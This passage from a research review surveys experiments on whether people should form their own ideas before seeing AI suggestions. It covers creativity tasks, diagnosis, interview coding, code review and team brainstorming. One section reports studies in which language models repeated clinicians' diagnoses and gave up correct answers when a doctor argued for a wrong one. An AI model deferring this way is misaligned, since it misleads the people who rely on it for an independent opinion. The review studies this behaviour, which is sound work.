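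Before the main task, participants had two minutes to list unusual uses for a brick. Those who listed more uses gained more from the AI's early suggestions, whereas in the control group the number of uses was unrelated to the final score. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, by contrast, the less creative writers benefited most from AI. It would be premature to recommend early AI ideas for people who struggle to produce their own.

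In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 university students to improve a product. One group worked alone, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT, with guidance, to improve, develop and evaluate them. All three groups then had to invent a product without ChatGPT.

On the first task, the students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions. Those who thought first did no better than those who had no AI. On the second task, the students who had used ChatGPT freely did only as well as those who had always worked alone, and the students who had thought first did better than both groups.

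The first result seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that late suggestions worked better than no AI, possibly because the two groups used AI differently. Fan and colleagues' participants received finished ideas that they might never have thought of, while the think-first students used ChatGPT mostly to work on ideas they already had. The first use is like opening the memo after everyone at the clinic has written a list, and the second is like asking an AI system to improve the list. Only the memo is likely to add transport to a list that lacks it. The tasks and participants also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

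Wong and Qiu attribute the later advantage to how students worked with ChatGPT. The free users mostly told it to produce the solutions, while the think-first students more often used it to improve their own ideas. This difference statistically explained the think-first students' later lead in originality over the free users. But the think-first students also received guidance that the free users didn't, so it is unclear how much the order contributed. Two more groups would help separate the two effects, one that thinks first and then uses ChatGPT freely, and one that gets the guidance but has ChatGPT from the start.

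The experiment is more about learning than premature closure, but it still matters to a team that will face similar decisions again, sometimes without AI. Such a team might accept a less creative answer now in return for better thinking later, whereas a team with one urgent decision has little reason to. Using ChatGPT freely also did no visible harm on the second task. Those students lost their earlier advantage but did about as well as the students who had never had ChatGPT.

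### When AI helps define the problem

A trial at the business school INSEAD tested whether it matters if AI helps people decide what the problem is, before they look for solutions. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) registered the plan in advance in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. MBA students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify the possible causes, list all the strategic options they saw and choose the best. One group would work without AI, another would use a language model to identify the causes and develop the options, and a third would identify the causes alone and use the model only for the options.

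*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a later working paper, reports results for 305 students. AI increased the number of alternatives, but the alternatives had less strategic focus when students had also used AI to define the problem. This didn't happen when students defined the problem themselves before using AI.

Under the registered plan, two coders would measure this by using written criteria to classify options as strategic or operational, without knowing which group a student was in. The researchers would then look at the number of strategic options and their share of the total. In business, a strategic option usually changes what a company offers, to whom or in which markets, while an operational one makes the existing business run better, for example by cutting costs. For the clinic, reminders and double-booking would be operational. Replacing some visits with telephone consultations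 would be closer to strategic, since it changes the service itself.

Strategic focus describes the kind of alternatives students consider, so it can fall while the number of alternatives rises. For example, if a student lists four options alone, two of them strategic, and eight with AI, three of them strategic, the strategic share falls from 50% to 38% even though the student has more options of both kinds. If the researchers mean the share, less strategic focus doesn't imply that students considered fewer strategic options.

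A smaller share of strategic options doesn't imply less variety. A student with four strategic options and no operational ones has an effective number of categories of 1. If AI adds four operational options, the effective number rises to 2 while the strategic share falls by half. Whether that smaller share is a loss depends on the company. If profits are falling because of waste in the factories, the operational options may be the ones it needs.

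The result is still worrying for a team that starts from an AI draft, because a draft nearly always contains a view of what the problem is. The clinic's memo, for example, attributes missed appointments to forgetting. If that view limits the options people list, then before opening the memo, it may be more important for the team to write down what it thinks the problem is than to list solutions.

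The trial doesn't fully separate the effect of using AI to define the problem from the effect of having more AI help overall. Students who used AI to define the problem also used it for the options, and the plan included no group that used it only to define the problem. The researchers suggest that the AI's account of the problem anchored the later search, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also planned to code whether options would continue, expand or abandon the company's current strategy, which could help show what the AI steered students towards.

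### Variety, or only distance from the AI?

The table compares the four experiments. A dash marks an outcome that is not among a study's main findings.

| | Qin and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Wong and Qiu | *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Arguments for a health claim | Ways to reduce plastic pollution | Improve a product, then invent one without AI | Options for a company with falling profits |
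| Order | AI at once, or after three own ideas | AI in the first round, in the second, or never | ChatGPT used freely, after own ideas with guidance, or never | AI for problem and options, for options only, or never |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | A large language model |
| Number | 3.9 AI-first, 5.6 human-first (p = 0.063) | – | – | Higher with AI |
| Variety | No clear difference (p = 0.189) | – | – | Less strategic focus when AI helped define the problem |
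| Likeness to AI | Higher AI-first | Highest with early, labelled suggestions | – | – |
| Quality | – | Early AI best, then late AI, then no AI | Free use best with ChatGPT, thinking first best afterwards | – |

The row for variety has the least evidence. Only Qin and colleagues measured how much a person's own ideas differed from each other, and they found no clear difference between the two orders. If they subtracted the groups in the same order as in their other tests, the sign of their test statistic suggests that the AI-first group's ideas were slightly more varied, by about a third of a standard deviation. The data would then make it unlikely that thinking first has an advantage of more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

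This is not very surprising. The ready-made prompts asked for several ideas at once, so a person who borrowed from the resulting list would get some variety automatically. An AI draft with one main proposal doesn't offer that. Thinking first might therefore increase variety more when people would otherwise start from such a draft, but none of these four experiments gave participants one.

The experiments do support the claim that people who think first stay further from the AI's ideas. This could make different people's work less alike, even if each person's ideas are no more varied. Suppose the AI's text is the only thing two people's answers have in common, and each answer has a cosine similarity of *a* to that text. The cosine similarity between the two answers is then *a*². In Fan and colleagues' experiment, *a* was about 0.41 for people who saw labelled suggestions early, 0.37 for those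 who saw them late and 0.16 for the control group. The similarity between two people's answers in the same group would be about 0.17, 0.14 and 0.03.

By this estimate, delaying the AI suggestions until the second round would remove only about a fifth of the similarity they added when shown early. Real answers to the same question have more in common than the estimate assumes, and the effect might be larger without the label. Still, a health ministry that wants ten clinics to try different approaches shouldn't expect too much from having each clinic think for a few minutes before reading the same AI plan.

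A single team could benefit more than these experiments on individuals suggest. If the clinic's six members each write three ideas before seeing the memo, the team starts with up to 18 ideas from people who know different patients and do different jobs. Each list may be no more varied than one written with AI, but the lists may differ more from one another, which would give the team a wider range of ideas.

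Researchers could run a first test of this on Qin and colleagues' data, without a new experiment. They could repeatedly draw six writers who had worked on the same claim in the same order, pool their ideas, and compare the mean pairwise distance for the two orders. These would be nominal groups, so the comparison would show what ideas a team could bring to a meeting but not what it would do with them once people started talking.

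## Experiments with doctors, document analysts and code reviewers

Professionals might be harder for an AI system to influence than the students and volunteers in most experiments on AI ideas, because they have opinions of their own, as an experienced radiologist does when looking at an X-ray. Medical cases also have an accepted answer, so researchers can separate helpful influence from harmful influence. But doctors in these experiments usually tick boxes or fill in a fixed number of diagnoses, so the results concern agreement and accuracy more than the range of alternatives. Experiments with policy analysts and programmers are better for studying that range, because participants decided for themselves how long a list to make.

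### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 possible findings they could see in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. An AI system estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw the estimates with the image. The other eight first recorded a provisional answer, then saw the estimates and could revise it.

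The AI-first group agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and the human-first group on 89%. Both figures are high because most findings are absent from most images, and it is easy to agree that a finding is absent. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. The gap came mostly from findings that need no urgent treatment (76% against 65%) and was small for critical ones (67% against 65%).

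Findings near the 60% threshold show the flag's effect more clearly. The AI-first group reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. The human-first group reported 25% and 40%, a rise of 15 points. Because the human-first group answered before seeing any flags and rarely changed its answers, its rise must mostly reflect differences between the images. The flag therefore seems to account for roughly the remaining 13 points of the AI-first group's rise.

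The radiologists who answered first were less influenced by the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% in the AI-first group. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 90% for the human-first group and 91% for the AI-first group. The AI alone reached 94%.

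The human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Of these changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged. That is about 4% of all the flagged findings these radiologists looked at, so the share they reported must have risen from about 61% before they saw the flags to 65% afterwards. They were also less likely than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This looks like the "freezing" that Kruglanski and Webster describe. Recording an answer first kept the radiologists from settling on the AI's answer too early, but they may then have settled too early on their own.

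Answering first took about as long (191 seconds per image on average, against 189), though times varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. With only 19 participants, none of these comparisons is precise. All 33 findings were on the screen throughout, so nobody could overlook one.

### Whether the order changes the diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GPT-4 that wrote out possible diagnoses, its reasons and recommended next steps, which is much closer to a draft than a flag on an X-ray is. Seventy doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

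Twenty-seven doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and then revised or kept those answers. The AI-first group scored 85% and the human-first group 82%. The human-first group's initial answers, the benchmark for doctors without AI, had scored 75%. The AI alone scored about 87%.

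The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could not rule out smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the human-first order to 7.6 points in favour of the AI-first order. A large benefit from thinking first therefore looks unlikely on these cases, but a moderate benefit from seeing the AI first is quite possible.

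The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient (p = 0.026, confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Those parts carry 4 of the 19 marks, so the gap is about a third of a mark. Everett and colleagues appear to have treated cases as independent when they tested this difference, although each doctor contributed three or four, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

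The unequal group sizes have little effect on precision, since groups of 27 and 43 are about as informative as two groups of 33. A bigger concern is that the groups may not have been alike. Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors, and 56% of the AI-first group came from one Boston hospital, compared with 35% of the human-first group. The procedure also differed in more than order, because the human-first group automatically received a comparison of its answers with the AI's, which the AI-first group could choose to open.

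Unlike the radiologists, these doctors reconsidered their answers. In the human-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Perhaps a written argument is more persuasive than a red triangle next to the name of a finding. The doctors also had to go back to their answers and decide whether to keep them.

In another experiment with physicians, reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis performed best, those who received it together with the clinical information came second, and those without advice did worst. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and those who had diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

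The two experiments may conflict because skill at rejecting bad advice matters more when advice is often wrong. Everett and colleagues' AI scored higher on average than the doctors did in either order, so the doctors had less bad advice to reject. This is only a guess, and testing it would require varying both the AI's accuracy and the order in one experiment.

To broaden doctors' thinking, Everett and colleagues had the AI list five diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the three of each that the doctors had to provide. A longer list doesn't necessarily improve the decision. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate than physicians without AI, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 9 points better.

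### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The human-first order has a drawback too, because the AI may be influenced by people's views if they share them. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that it often seemed not to, so the team checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each group.

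When doctors went first and shared their view, the AI's list contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time (14 of 29). When the AI went first and saw only the case, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time (1 of 29). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six cases, and the team decided on this check after seeing the transcripts, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

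In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the same effect on a much larger scale, without live doctors. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini from 2025. Each variant diagnosed every case 20 times from the case alone, 20 times with an expert's diagnoses and next steps added, and 20 times with misleading input. To make the misleading input, they removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

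| | Case alone | With expert input |
|---|---|---|
| AI's list shares at least three diagnoses with the expert's | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| AI's list shares at least three next steps with the expert's | 20.3% | 53.8% |

Expert input raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis without giving any argument against it, and some models then left it out too, although they would have found it from the case alone.

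Individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. When Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on cases and answers from Everett's trial, the share of its lists with at least three of a doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% after it saw the doctor's answers. The copying in that trial therefore seems real, but it may be much weaker in newer models.

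Adding a statement that the doctor wasn't confident also helped. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. Arguing with a model was less useful. When GPT-4o was wrong, it always accepted the doctor's correction, but when it was right and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it gave up the correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up only 6 to 7% of its correct diagnoses, but it accepted only 26 to 28% of valid corrections.

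A doctor who asks for a second opinion usually treats agreement as reassuring. Suppose she is right 60% of the time, and an AI that hasn't seen her diagnosis names the same one in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. If the two agree, the probability that she is right rises to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

Now suppose the AI has seen her diagnosis and repeats it in 95% of the cases where she is right and 75% of those where she is wrong. The AI will then agree with her much more often, but its agreement raises the probability that she is right only to 66%.

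The clinic's manager could create the same problem by asking only how to remind patients, because the team might take the resulting memo as an independent opinion. If the six members wrote down their own ideas first, the memo wouldn't influence those ideas, but it would still reflect how the manager framed the question.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that users get the AI's answer before telling it their own, at least with models that tend to conform. This keeps the AI independent, but a doctor who reads its answer before forming a view is no longer independent herself. The two opinions are independent only if the doctor records her answer without seeing the AI's and the AI receives the case without hers.

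### A comparison in which answering first brought more agreement

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found nearly the opposite of Fogliato and colleagues' result. They tested PULSE, an AI system that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then again after reviewing PULSE's answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had PULSE's answers from the start.

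Accuracy was similar in the two groups. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 48 to 56% of cases for the doctors who answered first, and in 45 to 62% for those who had PULSE from the start. But the doctors who answered first matched the AI much more closely in which cases they got right. The correlation between a doctor being right and PULSE being right was 0.72 to 0.88 for them, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others.

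The doctors had good reason to change their minds, since PULSE was right in 57% of cases and junior specialists without help were right in 35%. Those who answered first corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing its answers. Fogliato's radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, and their accuracy was within a few points of the AI's. A doctor who is unsure of their answer to a hard case may be more willing to adopt a good one than a doctor who has already completed a routine task. If so, recording an answer first has no fixed effect on agreement, because people who disagree with the AI may either defend their answer or give it up.

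The experiment, with groups of five and six members, is too small to establish this. The groups also had different levels of training, and the doctors who answered first looked at every case twice.

PULSE could at least have widened the doctors' search. Across all 82 cases, it listed 270 different diseases, compared with 209 for a senior specialist, an average of 198 for junior specialists and 148 for residents. But PULSE and the doctors worked separately, so these counts don't show how many more diseases a doctor considers when given PULSE's list.

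### Policy experts with a list of topics

Analysing interviews is more like writing a policy memo than diagnosis is, because nobody knows in advance how many topics the interviews contain. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) gave four policy experts transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and asked them to list the topics. Two worked from the transcripts alone. The other two also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, which had marked where each topic came up in their transcripts.

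The pair without AI produced a joint list of 27 topics, and the pair with AI produced one of 12. Much of this difference arose after the search. The experts without AI had individually listed 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and they kept all 27 different topics. The experts with AI had listed 14 and 12, with 6 in common, and they cut their combined pool of about 20 topics to 12. Their pool was about a quarter smaller than the other pair's, and the rest of the gap arose at the screen.

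With two people in each condition, a gap of 27 to 20 could reflect who was in which pair. One of the experts without AI listed 14 topics, as many as one of the experts with AI. How the experts used the AI's list is more informative. Although they initially found its labels too general, they mostly merged or removed topics and seldom added new ones, so they did little to look beyond the list.

All four experts then met and agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were entirely missing from the AI's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of them came up rarely, but civil society advocacy covered 16% of the first set of interviews. According to the researchers' notes, the experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance although it took up a small part of the transcripts. If all four had started from the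 AI's list, they might never have discussed these five topics.

In a second stage, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of new transcripts, each working on one transcript with the AI's suggestions and one without. Their agreement with the AI averaged 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. It rose for every transcript, by 9 to 48 points. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96.

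Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions clearly changed the labels, but nobody had established which labels were right, and a paragraph about police use of facial recognition could reasonably go under several topics. Collins's objection applies here too, because an expert who finds the AI's label acceptable may have no reason to look for another. The experts' speed is stronger evidence of anchoring, because at 225 words per minute an expert hardly has time to read a paragraph, consider 20 possible topics and then compare their own choice with the AI's.

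### Code reviewers with a list of faults

Before programmers add a change to a shared program, a colleague usually reads it and comments on any problems. Such code review is the closest thing to a design review that researchers have tested with AI. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. They started another third from a review by ChatGPT, which they could edit, and the rest from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as AI-generated.

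The table gives averages per review, except in the last two rows. The number of issues developers added themselves can be calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the developers received | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues they added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
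| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that all the reviews together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

These developers did look beyond the AI's list, adding about five issues of their own. People without AI found 7.7, but some of those would already have been on the list. The complete review allows a fairer comparison. Developers without AI found about half of the planted faults, or roughly two per program, so about 5.7 of their 7.7 issues were other problems. Developers who received the complete review added 5.6 other problems. By this rough count, having a list didn't reduce the search.

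The result is less encouraging for ChatGPT's list, which included 42% of the planted faults on average. The final reviews contained a median of 50%. People without AI found half of all the faults. If the developers given ChatGPT's list had found half of the faults it missed, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they found about one in seven of them. One fault that ChatGPT missed was a function for converting numbers to base 16 that used base 8. The faults it missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would explain part of the shortfall.

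Tufano and colleagues attribute this to bias, because developers with a list concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Lack of time could also explain it. Reviews took about as long with AI as without, and developers with ChatGPT's list had to spend some of that time checking nearly nine comments. Independent programmers rated the extra issues ChatGPT raised as less serious, on average, than the planted faults. A developer could therefore spend much of the review on minor issues without being anchored, much as the clinic's team spends its hour on the budget and the tone of the messages.

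The last row of the table shows that developers with ChatGPT's list tended to comment on the same lines of code as one another. They commented on about as many lines per review as developers without the list, but together they covered 371 different lines instead of 484. A company that has two people review important code will gain less from the second person if both start from the same AI review.

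Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after developers have submitted their own comments, but they didn't test that order. The results from Fogliato's radiologists suggest that people may then ignore much of it. Adding a missed fault to a list is easier than reversing a diagnosis, though, because the reviewer doesn't have to withdraw anything. ChatGPT's list came from GPT-4, which much better models have since replaced, so the condition with the complete review, which the researchers considered unrealistic in 2024, may now be the better guide. In that condition, the reviews contained all the planted faults, and the developers still found other problems.

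Later work on code review mostly measured other things. Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them notice more.

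*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The extra time disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to the code's author but collapsed them for reviewers. This supports the idea that checking AI text takes time reviewers could spend on their own search for problems. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no significant fall in the number of human comments per change after a company introduced an AI reviewer, but the count doesn't show whether those comments covered different problems from the AI's.

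In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* still cited Tufano and colleagues' experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how reviewers think when an AI wrote the code. That situation is closer to a meeting about an AI draft than Tufano's experiment was, because the reviewers would have to question a finished proposal, whereas Tufano's developers received a list of criticisms.

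## Experiments on teams that use AI

Most of the doctors, analysts and programmers in the experiments described so far read the AI's output on their own. A team might handle it differently, but few researchers have tested this. In the most informative experiment, Huang and colleagues gave teams the same language model at different times.

### Three stages and five schedules

Each of the 148 teams consisted of three students, who sat apart and could communicate only through a shared chat. They had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more creative and feasible products. For the first 15 minutes, their instructions were to collect as many ideas as possible and not to decide anything yet. At minute 15, every team began screening its ideas, with 15 minutes to select and develop the best ones and another 10 to check and submit the result.

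Some teams could use the AI system (DeepSeek V3.2) only during the search stage, some only during the selection stage, some throughout, and some not at all. A fifth set of teams could use it during the search stage, with a warning attached to every answer. Members consulted the AI privately, and their teammates saw an answer only if someone shared it in the chat. Four experts rated every proposal, mainly for originality, without knowing which teams had used AI.

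Huang and colleagues designed the experiment to explain findings that seemed to conflict. In experiments on design work, Hou and colleagues had found that AI helped while people were thinking of ideas but slowed experts down when they carried the ideas out, which favours early AI. Qin and colleagues had found that writers stayed further from the AI's ideas if they thought first, which favours late AI. According to Huang and colleagues, what matters is whether an option arrives before or after the screen, not how early it arrives. Qin's writers got the AI's ideas before any selection in both orders, so that experiment was about fixation, not screening.

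### A model of early and late ideas

In their mathematical model, the AI's ideas are as good on average as the team's own. The team has n ideas, the AI adds a more during the search, and the team keeps the k best. Let M_k(N) be the expected average quality of the k best out of N ideas. Early AI then raises the quality of the ideas the team keeps by the *screening premium*:

M_k(n + a) − M_k(n)

The premium is positive because the best two of twenty ideas tend to be better than the best two of four.

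Ideas that arrive after the screen have two disadvantages. If the team adds r of them without comparing them with the ones it has already chosen, their expected quality is only the overall average, μ. The team must also divide its remaining work among k + r proposals instead of k. The total advantage of early over late access is

[M_k(n + a) − M_k(n)] + r/(k + r) × [M_k(n) − μ] + [h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r))]

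where B is the effort available for developing proposals, β is the extra effort that AI contributes during selection, and h(e) is the quality a proposal gains from an amount of effort e.

Suppose the values of the clinic's options are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The team has four ideas of its own and keeps the best two. AI used early adds 16 ideas to the pool. AI used late supplies two ideas, which the team adds without comparing them, and doesn't help develop proposals. Developing a proposal adds 12 points if the team splits its time between two proposals, and 8 points if it works on four.

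| | No AI | Early AI | Late AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas compared at the screen | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Average value of the best two | 70 | 93 | 70 |
| Average value of all ideas submitted | 70 | 93 | 60 |
| Added by development | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Result | 82 | 105 | 68 |

Using AI early beats using it late by 37 points: 23 from having a larger pool of ideas, 10 from leaving out unscreened ideas and 4 from developing ideas more thoroughly. A team gains the 23 points only if it can recognise its best ideas, because a team that chose at random would keep ideas worth 50 on average, whether it had four or twenty.

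A team might keep an idea without comparing it because comparison takes time. In one of the researchers' numerical examples, a comparison takes a tenth of the selection stage, which would be 1.5 minutes in the experiment. The team should then compare a new idea with its existing ones only if about 7 minutes or more remain. With less time left, it does better to develop the proposals it already has. It still keeps the new idea because it expects some credit for each extra proposal. The students expected this too, because the researchers had told them that quantity would count a little.

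The clinic's team gets no such credit, because it has to choose one plan. By the same reasoning, it would discard an average late idea without examining it. If somebody mentioned evening appointments in the last few minutes of the meeting, the others might sensibly decide that they had no time to discuss them. A shortage of time that leads the students to submit too many proposals could therefore lead the clinic's team to end its search prematurely.

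### Earlier AI, better ratings

Teams that had AI during the search stage were rated 0.36 points higher, on a scale of roughly 1 to 7, than teams that had it for the same length of time during selection. This is a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.018). In the table, a team's "own" ideas are those in its notes that did not match any AI suggestion.

| | No AI | AI in search | AI in search, with warning | AI in selection | AI throughout |
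|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the AI per team | – | 14.9 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 30.0 |
| Ideas in the pool | 3.9 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| The team's own ideas in the pool | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Submitted text that matches material from before the screen | 22% | 71% | 51% | 5% | 32% |
| Proposals submitted | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Average expert rating | 4.39 | 4.88 | 4.71 | 4.52 | 4.87 |

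This is good but not overwhelming evidence for an effect of timing. The result remained significant after the planned correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.048), but not after two stricter ones (p = 0.086 and 0.107). The four experts agreed only modestly with one another, but each rated the early teams higher on average than the late ones.

These ratings are averages over all of a team's proposals. If we compare only each team's best proposal, early AI beat no AI by 0.65 points and late AI beat no AI by 0.43, so late AI was clearly useful. Part of late AI's gain is automatic, because the highest of 3.6 imprecise ratings tends to be higher than the highest of 2.1. The remaining gap of 0.22 points between early and late AI could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

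#### Can the larger pool explain the gain?

Huang and colleagues checked whether the screening premium is large enough to explain the advantage of early AI over no AI. They assumed that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.473 rating points, which they estimated from the experts' ratings after allowing for disagreement between the experts. The best two of 20 ideas are then on average 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 4 are 0.66 above it. The premium is

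0.473 × (1.64 − 0.66) = 0.46 points

which is very close to the observed gain of 0.49.

The close match may be partly luck. The calculation treats the 20 ideas as independent, but AI ideas often resemble each other, and similar ideas offer less choice. The idea count may also be too high, because the researchers split members' notes wherever a new list item began, so five features of one product could count as five ideas. And the teams that had AI throughout did just as well with a pool of 12.5 ideas as the early teams did with 19.8, although having AI during selection may have made up for the smaller pool.

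The calculation also assumes that teams always recognise their best ideas, which is doubtful. If teams chose well at the screen, proposals based on ideas from before it should have been better than proposals that first appeared after it, but the experts rated the two kinds about equally. The researchers suggest that teams may have chosen poorly from their own small pools, or that AI's help during selection may have made up for the loss. If the first explanation is right, the case for the screening premium is weaker too, since a team that can't pick the best two of four ideas will probably struggle to pick the best two of twenty.

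### What happened to the teams' own ideas

Early teams wrote down far fewer ideas of their own, but they kept communicating. They entered about 1,600 characters in the chat during the search, including some text from the AI, compared with 600 in teams without AI. They may have moved from inventing ideas to discussing the AI's.

The teams that got AI only during selection came closest to the human-first order. They searched for 15 minutes without help, but abandoned most of their own ideas once they had AI. Only 11% of their early ideas reappeared in the submission, compared with 32% in teams without AI, and 5% of the submitted text matched anything from before selection. Rewording by the AI doesn't seem to explain this, because a method that recognises paraphrases gave similar results.

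Writing ideas down first gets them into the pool, but the team can still drop them when the AI's more finished suggestions arrive. The radiologists in Fogliato's study, by contrast, kept almost all the answers they had recorded. Each radiologist had given a definite judgment on a specific image, whereas the students' notes were rough ideas that nobody had to defend. If someone at the clinic writes "evening appointments" on a list, the team may still drop the idea after receiving a four-page memo about reminders.

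The late teams also used AI to search for new options, although their instructions were now to select and develop. They devoted 29% of their requests to new options, compared with 11% among teams that had AI throughout. Both groups had the same AI system with the same instructions during those 15 minutes, and the teams that had already used it had been chosen at random, so earlier access must have caused the difference. Some of the late teams' first requests may have been made just to learn how the system worked, but when each team's first three requests were excluded, the shares were still 21% and 9%.

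In one sense, these teams did the opposite of closing prematurely. They had few ideas and reopened the search as soon as they could do so with little effort. But they had little time to compare what they found. The late teams copied about 16% of the AI's suggestions from the selection stage into their submissions almost word for word, compared with 8% for teams that had AI throughout.

Teams also submitted some AI text that not every member had seen in the chat. This was true of 9.6% of the AI's suggestions in late teams and 3.9% in early teams. The difference was smaller, but still present, when comparing only similar kinds of request. In teams that had AI throughout, the share reached 29% during the final 10 minutes, when members often asked the AI to improve the wording. Similarly, after the clinic's discussion has ended, someone could add a paragraph to the memo that no one else has read.

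### A warning that reduced copying

In the fifth set of teams, a statement in bold italics followed every AI answer. It said that the output was only a starting point and might be inaccurate or incomplete, and encouraged members to discuss it with each other. The share of submitted text that closely matched the AI's fell from 65% to 47%.

The warning had no detectable effect on quality. The estimated change in the rating was a drop of 0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.49 to a rise of 0.15. The warning could still have been harmful, because a drop of 0.49 points would cancel the whole benefit of having AI during the search.

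The warning also did not lead teams to contribute more ideas of their own. Warned teams had fewer AI ideas in their pools, 12.3 instead of 18.6, but still only 1.3 of their own. They submitted an average of 2.2 proposals, compared with 2.9 for unwarned teams, though that difference may be due to chance. A manager who adds "please read critically" to an AI draft might therefore get a final memo with less of the AI's wording but no more alternatives from the team.

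### AI judges that missed the difference

Huang and colleagues also had ten language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, rate the proposals by the same criteria as the experts. The models' combined ratings agreed fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.61), and both groups rated teams with early AI above teams without AI. But the experts rated early-AI teams 0.59 standard deviations above late-AI teams, while the models rated the two about equally, with early-AI teams 0.08 standard deviations lower.

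One reason is that the experts' average rating fell by 0.18 points for each additional proposal in a submission, while the models' fell by only 0.06. This difference explains about a sixth of the disagreement over timing. Most of the rest arises because the experts gave the late teams' proposals lower marks for originality and usefulness, and the models did not.

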